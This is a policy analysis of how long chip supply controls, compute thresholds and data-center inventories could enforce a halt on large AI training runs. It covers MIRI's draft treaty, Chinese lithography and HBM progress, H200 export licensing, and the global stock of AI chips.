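# How long chip supply controls and data-center monitoring could hold an AI training halt

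## What a training halt has to prevent and why it depends on chips

A training halt is a stop to AI training runs above a set amount of computation, whether governments agree on it or some impose it on others. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) give four reasons for a halt: people could lose control of AI systems, malicious actors could misuse them, states could go to war over them, and whoever owns the best ones could gain far too much power. All three researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that thinks superhuman AI built with present methods would probably end in human extinction. MIRI has produced much of the detailed work on how a halt would operate.

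People who want more time disagree about how much is needed. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a larger MIRI team, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), drafted a treaty meant to last for decades if necessary. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, opposes a halt but wants slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on making AI systems reliably do what people intend.

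### Measuring a training run

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for a given input. In a training run, chips compute the model's output on an example, measure the error, adjust the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeat this an enormous number of times. Developers first pre-train a model on a huge body of text and other data. They then post-train it, often by reinforcement learning (rewarding good answers), to write code, solve problems or follow instructions. A halt has to cover both stages, because anyone can download a model's published weights and make it more capable with further training.

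The usual measure of a run's size is the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform, or FLOP. It is a simple product:

*training FLOP = number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization × time in seconds*

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated speed that it achieves in practice. It is always below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

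Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after a data-center chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Scher and colleagues set one H100e at 989 trillion FLOP per second in FP16, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 H100e for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilization. The run uses 1,000 × 9.89×10^14 × 0.4 × 8.64×10^6, or about 3.4×10^24 FLOP.

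Estimates of a training run's compute depend on the number format. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so two estimates of the same run can differ by a factor of two solely because they assume different formats. Scher and colleagues would count either the FP16 equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, which removes any gain from choosing a convenient format.

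### What it means for a halt to hold

A halt can hold despite attempted violations, as long as others can detect a banned run and respond before it finishes. How much time they have depends on the number of chips used. At 40% utilization, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about five years on 16 H100e, a little over three months on 300, and roughly a day on 30,000.

A halt can fail in three ways, and they call for different defenses.

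One thing a halt has to prevent is a covert project, in which a state or company secretly trains a banned model. The project can use only chips it has hidden, which limits its size, and the outcome depends on how soon somebody finds it.

Open withdrawal is a different problem, in which a party publicly leaves the halt and uses its declared chips for banned training. This is easy to detect, but the other parties may have very little time to act, because the departing party may already have hundreds of thousands of chips installed and running. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft treaty describes a 12-month notice period, during which the other members could make sure that the departing state does not keep the means to build superintelligence. A government that has decided to race might well ignore the notice period. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that leaving chips in existence makes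 breakout too quick. They write that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories instead, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They kept the chips in their plan so that people could go on using today's AI.

The halt also fails if a country that never joined develops the banned models. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a US–Chinese pause without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next country caught up. These are rough figures from 2025, and they measure the time to reach the existing frontier, not something dangerous. The risk that outsiders catch up is why the draft treaty denies them chips.

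Even a successful training halt leaves existing models in use. Barnett and colleagues point out that if dangerous systems already exist, governments have to restrict inference (the running of trained models) as well as training. The need for such restrictions has become more pressing since they wrote. By Amodei's account, AI progress has sped up drastically since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. During a halt, the same systems could look for training methods that need fewer chips.

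### Why chips and not data, ideas or people

Better AI comes from more computation, better data, better algorithms and the people who devise them. Computation is the easiest of these to police, for reasons given in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. Frontier training requires large amounts of computation, and the equipment fills large buildings that outsiders can notice. A government can withhold chips because they are physical objects, while anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm. Inspectors can also count chips and look up their speed and memory, but they have no comparable unit for measuring ideas.

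People fall somewhere in between. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could plausibly keep track of most of them. But knowing where researchers work does not reveal what they are thinking about, and the draft treaty relies on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to find out.

AI chips also depend on very few companies. Nvidia designs most of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures about 90% of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, in factories called fabs. TSMC prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor. Server makers then assemble the parts,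 and cloud and AI companies install them by the thousand. A handful of governments therefore have jurisdiction over all the steps that would be hardest for a newcomer to reproduce.

The main weakness of relying on chips is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reduce the computation needed for a given capability. Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate of about 3× a year. At that rate, the smallest group of chips worth monitoring also shrinks by a factor of three each year, until ordinary consumer computers become a concern. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. For this reason, the MIRI team would ban some AI research as well as large training runs, though they admit they are not excited about the proposal.

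### Where the draft treaty and existing laws draw the line

The MIRI draft is the most specific proposal for a halt, and its numbers recur in much of the later discussion. It would commit a coalition led by the United States and China not to develop artificial superintelligence, or come close to it, until people can do so safely. The team would have preferred limits based on what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they used FLOP as a stand-in.

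Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal, with exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code, give supervised access to its data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ban on further training of existing models would begin at 10^23 FLOP, because many of them already exceed 10^24 FLOP and their weights are public.

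Under a separate hardware limit, owners would have to register any cluster above 16 H100e (around $500,000 in 2025) and move it to a monitored site. A group of chips would also count if its combined memory exceeded that of 16 H100s. Chips in different places would count as one cluster if fast links joined them or if they shared a workload. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at full rated speed would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP. At 40% utilization, it would take 18 days. An owner who stayed just under the hardware limit would need years to reach the banned amount of training compute.

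Existing laws set much higher compute thresholds and don't ban training above them. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and requires developers to publish safety information and report critical incidents.

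| Training FLOP | What applies above it | H100e needed to reach it in 100 days at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring and prior approval (MIRI draft) | 3 |
| 10^23 | Ban on further training of existing models (MIRI draft) | 30 |
| 10^24 | Ban on all training (MIRI draft) | 300 |
| 10^25 | Risk and reporting duties (EU AI Act) | 2,900 |
| 10^26 | Publication and reporting duties (California) | 29,000 |

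Companies seldom publish the size of their training runs, so comparisons with the frontier are approximate. MIRI estimates that there were about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, the first of them OpenAI's GPT-4. The best evidence for 2026 is a statement from Anthropic, relayed in a forum post by backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, that most of the Claude models it released this year used at most 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and that many used considerably less. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest models could still have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of them. Nesov guesses about 3×10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0 and 1.5×10^27 for a run planned for January 2027.

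The proposed limit is therefore deliberately set at least 100 times below the largest training runs of 2026, but algorithmic progress could erode that margin. If progress continued at 3× a year, a developer could match a 10^26-FLOP model with 10^24 FLOP about four years later, without exceeding the limit. The draft's research bans and list of approved techniques are meant to prevent this, and its technical body could also lower the thresholds.

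In the forum thread, Anthropic's figures looked to backslashN like very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computation, because a secret project would need fewer chips than people had assumed. Nesov answered that it depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities require. Both points seem right. A run of 10^26 FLOP still takes about 29,000 H100 equivalents for 100 days, which is a lot to hide, but that is a tenth of the chips a run of 10^27 FLOP would need over the same period.

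### Policy in December 2026

No training halt is in force. The closest existing controls are US export restrictions, which have limited sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022. They are meant to slow a rival and do not limit how much anyone can train. They also do not cover most of the world's chips. According to the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the AI computing capacity delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A halt would need the same tools, but would have to apply them within the United States as well.

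Politics is moving toward tighter export controls and slower development, not a halt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then reach advanced AI first. He also backs three chip bills, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and its voluntary accord with AI companies encourages outside scrutiny of their work, but neither measure limits the size of a training run.

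Companies have gone a little further, at least on paper. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help improve later ones. It has also put off its next pre-training run by at least six weeks, and Amodei wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate, and it does seem too short to gain much time.

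OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, read this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by pretraining loss, which is how well a model predicts text before post-training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* but saw drawbacks in this one, noting that it takes no account of reinforcement learning, where models acquire many of their useful skills. Pretraining loss is also harder to use in a halt between rivals, because only someone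 with access to the model can measure it. By contrast, a foreign government that knows how many chips a site holds and how long they have been running can put an upper bound on the FLOP without the owner's help.

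## Stopping new chips: lithography machines, fabs and high-bandwidth memory

A count of existing chips is of limited use if factories keep making more, so enforcing a halt starts with controlling production. Four steps are hard for a newcomer to reproduce: building lithography machines, running the fabs that use them, making high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and packaging. A fab turns each silicon wafer into dozens of dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, and a packaging plant combines dies and HBM stacks into a finished chip. Nearly all the evidence on how long it takes to reproduce these steps comes from China, which has faced years of export controls and has the money and engineers to attempt it.

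### Lithography machines

Each of ASML's EUV machines has more than 100,000 components, and the company relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. This AI Futures Project forecast is one of the few detailed attempts to predict when China might make its own EUV machines. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, at the urging of the US. Without EUV, a fab can still print fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times on an immersion DUV machine, which focuses light through a film of water. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, uses this method to make 7 nm chips (smaller numbers mean denser circuits). TSMC began production at 7 nm in 2018 and is now at 2 nm.

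China has been trying to build an EUV machine in secret. Engineers in a secure Shenzhen laboratory, some of them formerly at ASML, finished a prototype in early 2025, according to StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors*, which draws on Reuters' reporting. When Reuters revealed the machine that December, it was generating EUV light but had not produced a working chip. Its builders salvaged parts from older machines and bought others second-hand through middlemen, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'*. They were struggling most with the mirrors, which only the German company Zeiss can make precisely enough. The government wants working chips from the machine by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

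The newest announcements are about EUV light sources, whose power limits how many wafers a machine can expose per hour. In October 2026 the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex showed a 15-watt source that is three to five years from mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). Tom's Hardware reports that a group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts and that ASML's production sources deliver roughly 600. The experts in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can develop a viable EUV machine within a decade, and one of them suspects that Beijing publicizes prototypes partly to get the export restrictions lifted. Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. Its executive Richard Yu acknowledged that China still relies on DUV and described chip designs with shorter wiring as a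 way to compensate, according to *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware* (2026).

The controls on immersion DUV are looser. ASML has 98.7% of that market too, but China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. China can still get one ASML model good enough for 7 nm chips, the NXT:1980Di. The Dutch government has required a license for that class of machine since September 2024, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*.

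The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, is meant to close this gap. As introduced in April 2026, it would ban selling or servicing immersion DUV machines anywhere in China. It would also cut off all foreign equipment and technical support to the plants of five Chinese chipmakers, including SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker CXMT, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026). After allies and American technology companies objected, the sponsors dropped some of the restrictions, but the version described in Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* kept the countrywide limit on immersion DUV. In July, senators planned to attach the bill to the annual defense act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article that the Office of Senator Banks reposted. In August, TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and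 Servicing* (2026) reported that Washington was also preparing to press the Dutch for a near-total ban on ASML's sales to China.

For a halt, the servicing ban could matter more than the sales ban. A sales ban stops China's capacity from growing, but the machines need spare parts and skilled maintenance, so a servicing ban could shrink the capacity China already has. Outsiders can't predict how fast it would shrink, because they don't know how many spares Chinese fabs hold or how much of the maintenance their own engineers can do.

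China has also begun producing immersion DUV machines. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Standard's *China starts production of home grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026). The machines need more testing and remain far from matching ASML's. They also may not be fully Chinese. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing a Financial Times investigation, reports that the model SMIC and Huawei have been testing uses Zeiss projection lenses, though Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. A coalition could withhold these lenses as well as photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Chinese producers have less than 1% of the photoresist market even for the kinds that DUV machines use, and much of the rest comes from Japan.

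Forecasts of when China will no longer need ASML vary a good deal.

| Forecaster | Immersion DUV | EUV | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2032–2038, commercial production at 7 nm | 2037–2044, commercial production at 5 nm | ASML's own history |
| UBS, reported by The Next Web | 2028–2031, machines in high-volume manufacturing | No viable machine before about 2036 | Chinese patents on light sources and lasers |
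| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, cited by AI Futures Project | By 2030, fully domestic machines | By 2030, pre-commercial machines | Industry analysis |
| Reuters' sources on the Shenzhen prototype | No forecast | First working chips in 2028 (target) or 2030 | People familiar with the project |

Much of the disagreement is about whether success means one machine that prints a few good chips or a fab that runs it day and night at a tolerable defect rate. The second can come years after the first. ASML had arguably pre-commercial EUV machines from 2006, but commercial production with EUV began only in 2019. Patel's forecast and AI Futures Project's could therefore both be right.

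AI Futures Project derived its EUV range in two ways. The first was to assume that China would take as long as the industry did, which was 23 years from the first commercial EUV consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5 nm production in 2020. That gives 2038 if China's effort began with the "Made in China 2025" plan of 2015, and 2044 if it began in earnest in 2021. The second was to match the Shenzhen prototype to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006–2008, which came 12 to 14 years before 5 nm production. This gives 2037–2039.

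These base rates come from a single company, and China could move faster. It knows which approaches worked, has hired former ASML staff, has repeatedly hacked ASML, and has state backing that ASML's suppliers never had. AI is the biggest unknown. The forecast treats its effect on research as a large source of uncertainty, and Chinese engineers could keep using today's models throughout a training halt. Testing on real wafers would still take time. The late 2030s seem a fair central estimate for Chinese EUV, but plans for a ten-year halt should allow for an earlier date.

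### Fabs and the number of chips they make

American rules bar TSMC and other foreign fabs from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies. That leaves SMIC, which has tried to reach 5 nm but apparently loses too many chips to defects. SMIC is also much smaller than TSMC, with revenue of $8 billion in 2024 against TSMC's $122 billion in 2025. It can add 7 nm lines as long as it can get immersion machines, but it cannot effectively go further without EUV, so China can't have an equivalent of TSMC any earlier than the lithography dates allow.

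Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of two. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's report for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites a US Commerce Department estimate of 200,000 AI chips for all of China and figures of 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. The research firm SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could have as many as 1.5 million dies made but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. Counting dies can therefore make Huawei's output look several times larger than counting finished chips does, especially as its main AI chip, the Ascend 910C, contains two dies.

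Estimates for 2026 vary more widely. McGuire projects a million Huawei chips in the median case and two million in the aggressive case, rising to two million and four million in 2027. McGuire chose both cases to be generous to Huawei. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, cites an estimate that just under a million Nvidia H200s would be more than twice the number of comparable chips Chinese fabs will produce in 2026, which implies a much lower output of fewer than half a million.

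Nobody outside the companies knows how many of Huawei's Ascend dies SMIC makes. TSMC illicitly produced nearly three million of them for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, until it was stopped. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which draws on Epoch AI's data, counts about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs since early 2024. At one die for each 910B and two for each 910C, those chips would have needed 1.9 million dies, so TSMC could in principle have supplied them all. McGuire thinks SMIC may have made few or none. If so, Huawei has been relying on a stock of TSMC dies that will run out, and China's real capacity is lower than any of these figures suggest.

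Other Chinese designers, including Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, add about 1.2 million weaker chips, equivalent to roughly 200,000 H100s. ChinaTalk estimates the total from all Chinese companies to date at about 904,000 H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million. This estimate compares chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers, and real performance may be worse. DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, compared with the 77% its specifications suggest.

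### High-bandwidth memory and packaging

Without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast processor would sit idle much of the time, waiting for data. The United States has restricted sales of HBM to China since December 2024, which largely cuts Chinese companies off from HBM made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Huawei has relied mainly on memory bought before then. Its long-term replacement supplier is CXMT, which makes China's ordinary memory chips and is trying to make HBM.

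Little is known about how much HBM CXMT makes. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei had enough HBM from all sources to finish 200,000 to 300,000 910C chips in 2025. Each chip carries eight stacks, so that would be 1.6 to 2.4 million stacks. Once Huawei's stockpile is gone, CXMT would have to supply about that many each year to keep Huawei's production steady.

There are fewer forecasts for HBM than for lithography, but China will probably replace foreign HBM sooner than foreign lithography machines. CXMT already makes DRAM, the memory that HBM is built from. It can raise money easily, since its shares rose 470% on their first day of trading in Shanghai in July, and it is among the companies due to receive the first Chinese immersion DUV machines. A coalition should expect the HBM barrier to last a few years, depending mostly on how many working stacks CXMT can make. The MATCH Act would target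 that output by restricting CXMT's access to equipment and servicing.

The memory controls also have a gap. McGuire points out that the H200 contains HBM3e, which the United States bans from export to China as a separate product. Each H200 sold to China under license therefore supplies six stacks of that memory.

Advanced packaging offers the least leverage. TSMC does most of the packaging for Nvidia's chips, and a shortage of capacity can delay deliveries for months. But Huawei's suppliers already package Ascend chips in China. Packaging can also use much coarser lithography than chipmaking, and it is the only market where SMEE, the older Chinese lithography company, has sold its machines. Withholding packaging equipment could lower Chinese yields and slow expansion, but China would not have to wait a decade for a substitute.

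### From memory stacks to H100e

When memory is the scarce input, annual output follows from a short calculation:

*finished chips = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip × packaging yield*

Suppose CXMT supplies two million usable memory stacks a year. At eight stacks per chip, Huawei can start packaging 250,000 910Cs. If 80% of them work (an assumption, since the actual yield is secret), Huawei finishes 200,000. At 0.77 H100e each, that is 154,000 H100e a year, or 120,000 by DeepSeek's measure of real performance.

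Huawei's chip output rises in proportion to its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) until something else runs short. SemiAnalysis's figure of 1.5 million dies would let Huawei start on 750,000 chips, which would need six million stacks of HBM. CXMT could triple its supply of stacks before dies became the limit. Until then, an extra HBM line would add more to China's computing capacity than an extra line at SMIC, so inspectors or export officials with limited time should look at memory first.

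Though small compared with Nvidia's output, this is a large number of chips in the context of a halt. A 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs 29,000 H100e, so even this year of production, limited by the memory shortage, would equip five such runs at once.

### What licensing the H200 did to the controls

American policy on finished chips has changed direction more than once within a year. In October 2022, the United States banned sales to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, and it later tightened the limits. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would allow sales of the H200. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, previously the best chip Nvidia could sell in China, and nine times the maximum allowed under the export thresholds.

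The rule followed on January 13, 2026, and officials began to review such licenses case by case instead of presuming they would refuse them. According to Tang and Tran, shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users, and buyers had to identify who would use the chips, including remote users. The chips also had to pass through a US laboratory, which allowed the government to collect a 25% tariff. Tang and Tran doubted that anyone could enforce the limits on use once the chips were in China. The head of the export-control bureau pushed staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

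Beijing was mostly responsible for keeping the chips out of China. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies. According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), each was allowed up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Several large internet companies received about 10,000 each. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong in November because China had withheld permission to import them, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips in the quarter to October 25, then stopped shipping them. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not explain why or say whether the stop was permanent.

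An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so the Hong Kong stock comes to roughly 600,000 H100e, or almost four years of Huawei production in the example above. The chips also contain about 3.6 million HBM stacks. A single licensing decision put all of this within China's reach, and the United States no longer controls whether the chips cross the border.

On November 16, new US rules barred advanced American chips from foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). These rules may matter more than the end of H200 shipments. ChinaTalk estimated that chips rented abroad made up about a million of the 2.8 million H100 equivalents available to Chinese companies, the largest category in its estimate.

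Washington relaxed its main restriction on chips after a summit and months of lobbying by Nvidia, without any change in the technology. Such an easy change in policy is worrying for a halt, because a ten-year export control would have to survive at least two presidential elections and much more lobbying. Writing the limits into law or a treaty would make them harder to reverse, and the chip bills in Congress would put some of them into law.

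### China inside the halt, and China outside it

If China joined, the coalition could inspect its production instead of estimating it. Few fabs can make AI processors, and few plants make HBM, so the coalition could realistically keep resident inspectors at all of them. They could count wafers going in and dies coming out, and check which designs were in production. Each chip design needs its own set of masks (the templates for the circuit pattern), so a fab cannot easily switch to a banned design between visits.

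Idling the fabs would be simpler to verify, since an inspector only has to confirm that nothing is running. But 7 nm lines also make phone processors, so China would give up far more than AI. An idled fab also keeps its machines, so a government that changed its mind could restart it much sooner than it could build a new one. Inspecting working fabs costs less and seems easier to agree on, though China would have to let foreigners into an industry it has spent years hiding from them.

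China would want the same access in return, and most of what there is to inspect is outside China. McGuire assumes that Nvidia made 4.5 million AI chips in 2025 and would make 6.75 million in 2026, nearly all at TSMC. If a halt idled SMIC but not TSMC, almost all of the world's new computing capacity would still be built. The members would have to send TSMC's output only to declared sites, or stop making AI chips altogether.

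If China stays outside the coalition, the coalition can only refuse to sell it chipmaking machines, parts, servicing, photoresist, HBM and finished chips. The DUV machines China has already imported would keep working for some time. In McGuire's median case, Huawei makes a million chips in 2026, equivalent to at most 770,000 H100s. The worked example gives 154,000 H100 equivalents. Either amount is enough for at least five simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP each, and China could also use the chips it already has.

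Chip supply controls alone cannot stop a determined China from carrying out training runs of roughly the size that most of Anthropic's 2026 releases required. They can make much larger runs slow and expensive, and limit how many China attempts at once. That could still matter a lot if dangerous capabilities need 10^27 FLOP or more. The controls work much better against smaller countries, because few of them have a fab that could make an AI processor and none has the whole supply chain.

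### Could a country hide an advanced fab?

The Shenzhen project shows that a government can keep a large chip program quiet for years. The wider effort took six years and involved thousands of engineers across many companies and institutes. Managers isolated the teams so that none knew what the others were working on. Outsiders learned of the prototype months after it was finished, and only because people who knew about it talked to Reuters.

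But that was a laboratory with one machine that had never made a chip. A fab needs hundreds of machines, a cleanroom, ultrapure water, a lot of electricity and regular deliveries of specialized chemicals. Many of the suppliers are foreign, and each order for photoresist, a spare lens or a service engineer's visit is a chance for someone to notice the fab. Even secretive companies can leave traces. Aishengna has no website and has published nothing about its work, yet Reuters, with a source's help, named it within a day of the first report of its machines. Reuters also found in corporate and recruitment records that Aishengna shared an address with the lithography startup Yuliangsheng.

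A secret fab would not need to be big, though. A covert project would need about 38,000 working 910Cs to get the 29,000 H100e for a single large run. At 80% packaging yield, making them would take some 94,000 dies and 377,000 HBM stacks. A wafer has room for only about 80 dies this large, and many fail. If 30 per wafer are good, the project would need roughly 3,100 wafers, or 260 a month for a year. Large commercial fabs process tens of thousands a month.

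A production line that small could fit inside an existing chip plant or research institute, where analysts could not pick it out in satellite images. Diverting wafers from a known fab would be even easier, because the fab already has a legitimate reason for its machines, staff and deliveries. The best precedent is the nearly three million illicit Ascend dies that TSMC, the world's most closely watched chipmaker, made in a territory friendly to the United States while export controls were in force. A covert project could manage with 3% of that number.

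A secret fab therefore looks like a poor plan for anyone who already has open fabs, and nearly impossible for anyone who does not. Memory would be the harder part to divert. The project would need 377,000 stacks, about a fifth of CXMT's yearly supply in the worked example, and inspectors with access to the books would see a shortfall of that size. With China outside the halt, inspectors would not have that access. The coalition would depend on trade records, defectors and intercepted messages, and would probably learn of a diversion late.

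### Do controls speed up self-sufficiency?

A common objection to export controls is that they give China a reason to build the industry that would make them useless, and there is good evidence for it. Huawei turned to supporting Chinese equipment makers after it lost access to TSMC in September 2020, and SiCarrier, an equipment company that came out of Huawei, was founded the following year. Before the controls tightened, Chinese fabs had little interest in domestic lithography. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a Chinese lithography machine in its fab. SMIC is now testing one, and lithography machines improve mainly through this kind of use. China's main chip investment fund is looking to spend $48 billion in its current phase, and lithography is an explicit target.

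On the other hand, China was trying to build its own lithography machines before the export controls. It founded SMEE in 2002 to build DUV machines and made EUV a goal in 2015, four years before the Dutch blocked the first EUV sale. The H200 sales were a fair test of the alternative policy, selling good American chips to Chinese companies to keep them dependent on those chips. In February, Tang and Tran saw no sign that the sales were altering China's drive for self-sufficiency. Reports at the time said that Beijing was allowing some imports only if buyers also bought Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30. McGuire had argued in December that China's refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong make that harder to believe, since Beijing got access to the better H200 and still turned most of them away.

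McGuire responds to the objection mainly by arguing that the gap in output has stayed wide and is growing. Nvidia's best chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 and should be seventeen times as powerful by the second half of 2027. Even in the aggressive case, Huawei's total computing output falls from about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. If Huawei made a hundred times as many chips, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output.

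This is a strong argument about who is winning a race but a weaker one about a halt, because much of the widening gap comes from Nvidia's growth. In McGuire's median case, Huawei's production rises from 400,000 chips in 2025 to two million in 2027, even as its output falls from under 3% of Nvidia's to 1%. A coalition that stopped making AI chips would end Nvidia's growth but not Huawei's. China's annual chipmaking capacity would then matter most, and almost every estimate has it rising.

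The objection that controls motivate China to build its own chip industry still does not favor selling it more chips. Beijing has already decided to build that industry, so tighter controls now can add only limited motivation, while looser ones would give China more hardware immediately. The drawback of the controls comes later. If UBS is right about immersion DUV, the Dutch licensing system will become much less effective between 2028 and 2031, and a halt that began today would have to rely increasingly on controls on HBM and EUV machines, and on whatever China had agreed to let inspectors see.

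## Accounting for existing chips: stockpiles and smuggling

Controls on fabs and memory plants affect only future chips. The chips already running in data centers could carry out several hundred 10^26 FLOP training runs at once, so a coalition also has to find out where they are and who has them.

### The world's stock of AI chips

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e), measured by peak speed on 8-bit numbers, and about 16 million of these were in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The stock is much larger now. The computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. At that pace, cumulative sales would reach roughly 50 million H100e by the end of 2026.

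Five American companies, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google alone had about five million H100e. The best-known AI developers mostly rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of 1.7 million H100e for OpenAI and 1.2 million for Anthropic in December 2025, and cloud companies owned nearly all of those chips. An American regulator could therefore get most of the inventory from the records of five companies.

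Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times analysis quoted in the chip newsletter *Weekly*. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate, which leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's customs data suggest that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker. Inspectors in China would therefore have to find more chips for each unit of computing power than inspectors elsewhere.

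The basic sum for a registry is simple:

*unaccounted chips = chips made − chips registered − chips confirmed destroyed*

A count of existing chips would have to be accurate enough to reveal a very small number of missing ones. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs 29,000 H100e, which is less than 0.2% of the 16 million in operation at the end of 2025 and less than 0.1% of a stock of 50 million. Public estimates are far less accurate than that. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the 90% intervals for a given type of chip and quarter mostly span a factor of two. A coalition would need serial numbers and delivery records from the manufacturers. Nvidia's records would not be enough, since its chips provide only about 60% of the total computing power, according to the Taipei Times (2026). Huawei's records would be the hardest to trust, because the Chinese government could alter them before anyone else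 saw them.

The gap between the 20 million H100e sold and the 16 million in operation comes from Epoch AI's assumption that chips take about three months to go into service. On the day a halt began, millions of H100e would be with server assemblers, in warehouses or in unfinished data centers. These would be the easiest chips to lose track of, because chips in storage use no power, give off no heat and may change hands more than once before anyone plugs them in.

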